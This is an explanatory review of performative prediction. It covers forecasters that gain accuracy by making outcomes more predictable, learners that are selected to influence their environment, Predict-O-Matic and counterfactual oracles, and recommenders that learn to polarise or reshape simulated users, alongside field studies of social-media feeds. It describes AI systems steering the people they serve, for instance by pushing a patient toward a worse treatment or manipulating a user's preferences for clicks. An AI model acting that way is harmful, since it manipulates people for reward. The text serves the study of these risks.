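$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

while the optimiser minimises the *performative risk*

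$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

In the first formula, changing $\theta$ changes only how well the new model fits data produced under the previous model, whereas in the second it also changes the data.

The stable forecast still influenced the student, doubling their hours from one to two. But retraining never favoured a forecast because of its effect on the student, whereas the optimiser did.

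This example assumed that the variance falls. With yes-or-no outcomes, that can happen without a separate assumption, because an event with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Overstating the chance in this way lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

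Changing how a forecaster is scored doesn't easily remove its incentive to influence the outcome. A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster its best expected score only for reporting its true belief, but that guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that all such rules also give higher expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain. A forecaster that can influence the outcome can therefore raise its expected score by making the outcome more certain.

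Retraining doesn't always converge. If the student's average were $1 + 1.5p$, each round would move the forecast further from any stable value. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. They prove that retraining converges if people's reaction is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss.

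They also show that, under similar conditions, the stable point and the optimum lie close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that the two can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. To a lender, a model with lower performative risk is simply a better model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models induce. A model can meet that aim by predicting people better or by making them more predictable, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

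A good record doesn't show that a forecaster is harmless. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions can be at fault even when they are true. Suppose a school forecasts that every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, and teachers move their help from strong pupils to weak ones until the forecast is true. It now matches the results perfectly but gives no information about which pupils will pass. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts in equilibrium can match the distribution of outcomes exactly and explain none of the variation.

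### Two tests of what training reveals

The incentive to change the student exists in the study app, but plain retraining doesn't reveal it. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which training methods reveal this kind of incentive.

The first test is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers centred on zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes half of the next task fully predictable. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts the larger error now to make the next step easier.

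The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −½. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a horizon of one step, so it ought to defect. Cooperation counts as the failure because the agent gives up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

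Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. The rewards and the measure of error stayed the same, but large populations often failed. Shorter intervals made failure more likely because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

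This is partly because the outer loop optimises over a longer horizon than the learners do. A learner that has cooperated for ten steps is earning 0 while habitual defectors earn −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step.

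But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defection. It earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. At the next step the copy earns ½, because the move before it was cooperation, while the original defector earns −½ and comes last. The outer loop then replaces one defector with another, so defection doesn't spread to the three cooperators. A learner's current policy is evidence of its previous move, and selection can act on that correlation without taking future rewards into account.

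To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which tracks the average reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. They gave future reward no weight and used no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The averages were misleading because the agent usually repeated its last move, so most defections followed a defection and earned −½. Whenever defection's average rose above cooperation's, the agent switched to defecting, earned ½ once, and then earned −½ until defection's average fell below cooperation's again.

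This failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs overall, and only when the researchers started the game in the cooperative state and gave the agent an invented memory of a defection that earned −½. Otherwise the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail.

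### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article at the top of the page always raised that user type's interest in similar articles. How much the top article interested users also affected how likely they were to return.

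The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. The outer loop of population-based training selected for accuracy, and accuracy rose faster in the trials that used it. But the mix of users and their interests also changed faster in those trials, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the incentive, so tests on a weak prototype could miss it.

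Users in the simulation were certain to change somewhat under any training method, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased that change. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and it held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but measuring the size of its effect on real sites requires data from real recommenders.

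### Why context swapping worked only in the tests

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, which is one of its competitors, so cooperating no longer helps it get selected by the outer loop.

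In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, and Q-learning agents never became mostly cooperative. It worked less well for small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in users with the outer loop, and without the outer loop, it mainly made learning worse. The method needs interchangeable environments, and environments become less alike as learners influence the people in them. The copies of the site began with identical users but diverged as different recommenders changed those users. A learner moved from a site full of sports fans to one full of political readers faces a different task, and what it learned at the first site may be wrong at the second.

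### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) imagines a machine that forecasts almost anything and whose makers want only accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the story's main worries. If the machine forecasts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote on the basis of its predictions. The machine may therefore be able to choose among several forecasts, each of which would come true if announced. Some of these futures are easier to predict than others, such as Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, which the story calls "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

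In the story, part of the machine's network also develops aims of its own. Training keeps that part because its information is useful, even if it occasionally distorts a forecast to serve those aims.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, objected that nothing in ordinary machine learning would make the machine search for self-fulfilling forecasts. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. Even if its model of the world includes a device called Predict-O-Matic, nothing makes it connect that device's next announcement with the calculation it is doing now. It also can't use its own answer as an input before it has finished computing it.

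In the comments, evhub argued that training favours simple models, and that a model that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself is simpler than one that stores that information twice. Maxwell replied that easily predicting one's own outputs is different from recognising oneself as an entity.

Lukas Finnveden argued that the training data matter most. He agreed with Maxwell that a machine trained on outcomes it couldn't have affected, and then frozen, probably wouldn't seek self-fulfilling forecasts. But if developers train it on what happens after its own announcements, a version that finds self-fulfilling forecasts will make fewer errors, and training will favour it. Krueger and colleagues' results support his emphasis on what training selects for, since their learners had no concept of themselves.

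Demski himself replied that self-fulfilling forecasts can emerge even if nothing searches for them. If someone often asks the machine what they will do and tends to follow the answer, their behaviour becomes more regular. The machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts work even better as suggestions.

This drift can be strong even when the forecasts differ only slightly in reliability. Suppose that when the machine forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it forecasts B, B always happens. The machine forecasts each outcome as often as it occurred in the last round of data. If it starts by forecasting A half the time, A's share falls by 1% of its value each round, to about 18% after 100 rounds and eventually to almost nothing. B takes over because its forecast is more reliably self-fulfilling, even though the machine has no incentive to promote it.

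Maxwell later described another route to self-fulfilling forecasts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. A machine with no self-awareness may still assume that some other predictor is always right. To forecast an event that the other predictor will influence, the machine has to search for a self-fulfilling forecast, one that would come true if the other predictor made it.

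### An oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove the incentive. It uses *oracle* to mean an AI that can act only by answering questions, and assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its readers if that brought more reward.

Their *counterfactual oracle* sometimes answers without anyone seeing the answer. A small random share of questions triggers such an *erasure event*. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In every other case, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. If $o$ is the answer, $F$ the outcome, $S$ a proper scoring rule, and $I_E$ equals 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, the reward is

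$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

The oracle gets the most reward by answering $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer can't increase the reward, because people read the answer only when the oracle gets no reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle forecasts 6, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A forecaster that developers kept retraining on published outcomes would instead settle at 10.5, the forecast that would come true when published, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

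Which of these is more useful depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then keep from coming true. A health ministry, for example, would want to know how bad an epidemic will get if nobody acts on the warning. The same design would work badly for an investor who needs to know next year's actual profit.

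The design has practical limits too:

- Someone must be able to specify the question precisely enough for an automatic system to check the answer, and that system must itself resist manipulation.
- The oracle learns only from erasure events, each of which costs its users an answer.
- If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast.
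- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. The first could anticipate this and base its forecast on a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that erases answers only in the oracle's planning model, so users don't lose real ones. The variant's safety then depends on how well that model is built. In either version, the oracle's answers still have influence after the reward for it is removed, as the jump from 6 to 7.8 shows.

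### Forecasts for each possible decision

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each option, so that the forecast already accounts for how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that suitable conditional forecasts can have a correct answer even when making an ordinary forecast would always make it wrong, but that the usual scoring rules generally still fail to elicit that answer.

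Hudson illustrates the difficulty with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter. A predictor estimates the cure rate of each, and the patient chooses the treatment with the higher estimate. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. If it reports the true rates, the patient takes A and its expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports that A works only 20% of the time, the patient takes B and its expected score rises to −0.56. The predictor scores better by steering the patient to the worse treatment because B usually fails, which makes its outcome easier to predict.

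Hudson's solution queries two predictors and scores each by how much it outperforms the other. Steering the patient towards a case that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. In a toy experiment with eight possible actions, predictors trained without this competition became very accurate about the action the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved, and users made better choices.

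### Language models as forecasters

Developers can train language models to forecast without letting the forecasts affect the outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had already been settled, so no forecast could change the outcomes, and restricted the model to information from before a cutoff date. The loop would close if the developer published the model's forecasts on open questions and later trained it on their outcomes.

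*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a predictor that maximises its long-term accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable, and that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies to provide. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond by proposing that developers train only on a fixed dataset and never select a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if, among other assumptions, dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and harm requires coordinated errors across many answers.

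Hudson, however, lists a risk that may remain even when a model is trained entirely on historical data. The model might generalise in an unwanted way once it is in use and can recognise that its forecasts affect events. Bengio and colleagues answer that training doesn't directly encourage this behaviour, so the model would have to acquire it by accident. Their argument depends on their assumption about how rare such models are.

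How people respond to predictions is easier to test. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran experiments with 1,305 participants and no real forecasting model. In the main task, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held one dollar. Some participants were told that the second held three dollars if an AI had predicted they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Others were told that a random device had filled it. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Across two studies, more than 40% of those told about an AI prediction took only the second box, compared with 26% and 15% of those told about the random device.

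In a further study, 201 participants played five rounds against a supposed AI whose prediction for each person never changed. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. The increase came from the group always predicted to take both boxes. For that group the second box was always empty, so people who took only that box earned nothing and had an ordinary financial reason to switch. The prediction came true more often largely because it determined what each choice paid, as the bank's forecast does when it sets the interest rate. A developer judging the forecaster by accuracy would have rated it higher in the last round than in the first, even though its predictions were the same.

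## Recommender systems that learn from clicks

A recommender system makes many small predictions about each user and uses them to choose what the user sees. If a video app predicts that someone won't watch a documentary, the app leaves it out, and the person never gets a chance to prove the prediction wrong. The company then trains its next model on how people reacted to the videos the app did show them.

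### One cycle of a feed

Suppose Priya opens a video app on the train home. The app has millions of videos, too many to examine closely while the page loads, so a fast program collects a few hundred candidates, such as new videos from channels she follows and videos watched by people with similar viewing histories.

A slower model then predicts whether she would click on each candidate, how long she would watch it, and whether she would press "like". The company combines these predictions into a single score, using weights it chooses. If the score is expected minutes watched, a 30% chance of a ten-minute viewing scores 3 and a 10% chance of a twenty-minute viewing scores 2. The app sorts the candidates by score, applies rules such as a limit on videos from one channel, and fills the screen.

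Priya watches a video of a man restoring a rusty cleaver and scrolls past a report on a local election. The app records both reactions. The recommendation model takes her history as an input, so the next screen may already offer more restoration videos. When the company retrains the model, her reactions also change its weights, which changes its predictions for other people.

Priya's interests may have changed too. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that traditional research on recommenders has covered only how feedback affects the system. In their model, each interaction can also change the user's interests, $\mu_t$. Whether training favours such influence depends on how far into the future it counts rewards.

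### From the next click to the whole session

Suppose the app can show Priya either of two videos. She would watch the first for ten minutes and then close the app. She would watch the second for six minutes and then spend nine more on other videos. A recommender that counts only the next viewing picks the first, while one that counts the whole session picks the second, because it leads to fifteen minutes of viewing instead of ten. The viewing record doesn't show why she stayed. The second video may simply have suited her train ride better, or it may have given her a taste for something the app can keep supplying.

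*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from whole sessions. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, R_{t:T-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the recommendation at step $t$, $x_t$ is the information available to the recommender at that step, and $R_{t:T-1}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the session. Each recommendation becomes more likely in proportion to all the reward that followed it, including reward that came from a change in the user.

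The recommender in that paper can't experiment on users while it learns. It has only logs of an earlier recommender's sessions, which reflect what that recommender tended to show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old recommender showed the worst items most often. A learner that ignores this favours the items worth 5 and 6 points, because it in effect multiplies each item's value by how often the old recommender showed it. An *off-policy correction* fixes this by reweighting the records. If the new recommender would show an item three times as often as the old one did, the item's recorded reward counts three times.

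For a sequence of recommendations, the correction multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy is one and a half times as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the session gets a weight of about 58. A few unusual sessions can then dominate training, which makes it hard to learn the effects of long sequences from logs alone.

YouTube gradually lengthened the period over which it judged a recommendation. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people watched for longer over videos that attracted clicks. By 2019, Google researchers had trained a YouTube recommender with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, using a reward that covered several hours of activity after a recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) report in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that Facebook had also begun to build reinforcement learning into its products.

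These projects show that large platforms have trained systems on more than the next click, but not which method ranks any particular feed today. Several hours is also much shorter than the months over which someone's politics or hobbies might change. But long A/B tests can select for effects over months, even without reinforcement learning.

### When clicking strengthens an interest

A recommender can narrow someone's interests even if it looks no further than the next click. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they started:

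$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty$$

They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing an item forever. Roughly, there must be some level above which interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further. They also prove a stronger theorem, that the interest never comes back if each change is limited in size and the average drift away from the middle doesn't fade out.

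The simulation had 100 items, and the recommender showed the user five at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in each item started between −1 and 1, and higher interest made a click more likely. Each item had its own random number between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking an item added its number to the user's interest in it, and ignoring the item subtracted the number. Clicking therefore strengthened the user's interest for about half the items.

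The researchers compared five recommenders over 30 runs. One chose items at random. Two were *bandit algorithms*, which balance showing items that have done well against trying others. An "oracle" had exact data on the user's current interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. An "optimal oracle" did not use current interests and showed the items with the largest step sizes, meaning those where clicks would strengthen the user's interest fastest.

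Both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items, except under random recommendations. The optimal oracle changed the user fastest by far, followed by the ordinary oracle, the bandits and the random recommender. The optimal oracle also got the most clicks in the long run. So a recommender changes the user even if it only serves their current interests, and one that picks items for their effect on the user changes them more and gets more clicks. However, the researchers programmed the optimal oracle to pick items this way, so the experiment doesn't show that a learning system would discover the strategy.

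Unlike a real person, the simulated user also never tires of an item. An interest of 5 already produces a click more than 99% of the time, yet after 5,000 showings a strongly reinforcing item can push the interest close to 50. Because the model doesn't limit how far interests can grow, even random recommendations eventually make them degenerate, and the recommender only controls how fast that happens.

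Regularly adding new items helped limit the drift. Over 10,000 steps, a pool that grew more and more slowly was enough to stop the drift under random recommendations and nearly stop it under the bandit that always tried unseen items first. For the other bandit, the pool had to grow at a constant rate. Under both oracles, the drift continued at every growth rate tested. Inaccuracy was a less reliable safeguard. A little random noise in the oracle's rankings made the user change faster, because it helped the oracle find, by chance, the items for which clicks strengthen the user's interest most.

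### A recommender that learned to polarise simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. They began with a causal influence diagram in which the system observes clicks but not opinions. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because politics interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records of them, but they will react differently to an article about the federal government. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for opinions. This gives it the same path as Everitt and colleagues' diagram, from recommendations through opinions to clicks.

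Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering* "learnable" if the system could raise its expected reward by acting on this path. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't affect later preferences. This definition turns Krueger's question of whether a system pursues an incentive into a comparison between two trained policies.

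In the simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earned the recommender one point. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of posts from each of the other two sources. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts rose by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 75%.

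This could increase total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing posts, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, it can expect less than one click from them, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the ceiling. It can then expect about 17 clicks from the 23 left-wing posts that follow, for a total of about 18.

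The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning and then ran it 10,000 times on each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The simulated polarisation didn't affect centrists, and the recommender largely showed them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user that weren't included in training.

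A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whichever source had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because Q-learning kept converging on the polarising strategy even though a policy that didn't aim at polarisation did about as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because random choice would show a partisan user about three opposing posts, so the simple recommender also benefited from some polarisation.

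The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm can discover a multi-step strategy for changing its users without anyone describing it. But the researchers supplied the rule that opposing posts polarise people, basing it on earlier studies of social media. Real people respond less consistently than this rule assumes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have both lowered and raised polarisation.

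Kasirzadeh and Evans also doubt the remedy of using a model of the user's earlier preferences to predict clicks and rewarding the recommender for those predicted clicks. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender with an outdated model would keep treating them as uninterested. To avoid that, a designer needs a way to tell ordinary changes of taste from changes that the system caused.

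### Penalising departures from trusted changes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) list a few changes in preference that they trust, which they call *safe shifts*, without defining which changes are bad. They then penalise a recommender for moving people away from these shifts.

One trusted possibility is that the user's preferences don't change. The other is that they develop as they would have "naturally". Ideally, that means as they would in someone who could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations.

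If $u_t$ is the user's preferences at step $t$ and $x_t$ the item they choose, the item's value to them is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is larger the better the item matches the preferences. The penalised recommender maximises a sum of three such values for the same item:

$$u_t^\top x_t \;+\; \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t \;+\; \nu_2\, (u^{\text{rnd}}_t)^\top x_t$$

The added terms give the item's value under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much these terms count. In the experiment, all three terms had equal weight. The recommender is now penalized for turning a chess enthusiast into a gambling enthusiast, because the chess enthusiast would not have valued the gambling videos.

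The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually adopted more "convenient" preferences, meaning ones they expected the feed to satisfy better. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Whose preferences judge the chosen items | Next-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
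|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, which is the only measure a company would normally see. But the items it got users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The next-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

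With the penalty, a long horizon became an advantage. Judged by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender scored 6.21, while a next-step recommender with the same penalty scored only 3.61 because it couldn't plan to avoid later changes. The penalised long-horizon system got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

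These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. A real company would have to estimate that, so the researchers also trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten interactions each. It learned to infer preferences from past choices and to predict how they would develop under a different recommender. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overstated the score of the one that changed people most. An unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained on simulated users had an estimated combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, but its true score was 3.36. The penalised version had an estimated score of 15.15, close to its true score of 15.52.

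The method requires the designer to know how preferences lead to choices, since otherwise a click doesn't reveal what someone wants. A random feed is also a crude stand-in for having no feed, and Jiang's simulated users drifted under random recommendations too. Most importantly, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which they expected reinforcement learning to act on its incentive to change preferences, and they say this won't be true of every real setting. The simulation can therefore show that the penalty works when manipulation increases the system's reward, but not how often that happens on real sites.

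### Evidence that feeds change people

Arguments about real feeds often combine three claims: that feeds change people, that ranking by engagement selects posts people wouldn't endorse, and that some ranking system has learned to change people because doing so earns it reward. Field experiments mostly test whether feeds change people, and their results at first seem to conflict.

During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, they moved some users from the default algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Users with the chronological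 feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the experiment reduced the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The newest study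 from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%, also without a measurable effect on attitudes.

In one of the project's experiments, a study of about 23,000 people, researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users' accurate knowledge of the news fell markedly, according to Princeton SPIA, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

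These results don't prove that feeds have no effect on attitudes. Three months may be too short to change anyone's politics, especially around a bitterly contested election. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Meta also changed its ranking during the study period, so the control group didn't see the usual algorithm throughout. And all the experiments took something away from people who had already used these feeds, often for years.

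An experiment on X shows why that last point matters. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

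Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

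The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted conservative posts and political activists, and about 12% of those who switched to it ended up following at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8% of those who didn't switch. After the experiment, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who switches the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, so an experiment that only switches it off can miss the influence it has already had.

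The comparison is limited because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 participants were in that group. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. But the result conflicts less with the Facebook studies than it appears to. Neither the X study nor the Facebook studies found an effect on polarisation, and the shift on X is about the size of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, though they measured different attitudes.

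The finding also suggests a limit to legal remedies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. A user who switches to that version after five years still has the follows and habits that the profiled feed helped form.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on polarisation when they changed users' exposure to specific posts in the algorithmic feed. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then, for a week, moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

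Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American politics, which would be large for a one-week experiment, but both intervals nearly reach zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the shifts lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by about 5 points out of 100, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey.

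The two experiments on X are good evidence that the order and selection of posts can change what people think and feel, at least modestly. In one, the researchers chose the ranking themselves, and in the other they compared two complete feeds without knowing why X's algorithm ranked posts as it did.

### Engagement and endorsement

Whether people endorse what a feed shows them is separate from whether it changes them. A man who always slows down to look at car crashes doesn't want more crashes, and someone who can't resist reading a furious argument between strangers doesn't want more arguments. A system that learns to show that reader such arguments is exploiting an existing impulse rather than changing it.

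Researchers can't tell from clicks alone whether people want to see what they click on, so they have to ask. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that its engagement ranking selected with those in a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other party, which users said made them feel worse about that party. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected for them. This is direct evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they want to see, at least for political posts on one platform.

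The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows how misleading it would be to judge a feed by engagement alone. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more. The algorithm gave people what they wanted by the platform's usual measures, but likes and usage don't measure whether people were glad of it afterwards.

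### Whether influence pays on a real platform

The claim with the least evidence is that a ranking system has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward. For this to be true, the incentive to change people would have to be, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, present, revealed and pursued.

Piccardi and colleagues partly tested whether a recommender benefits from changing its users. Their reordering altered people's feelings towards the other party but had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reshared. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. On this evidence, a recommender would have gained little by making its users more hostile for a week. However, the study was too small to rule out gains that would matter to a platform. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07%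 of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance but would be large if real. A week is also too short to detect gains that build up over months.

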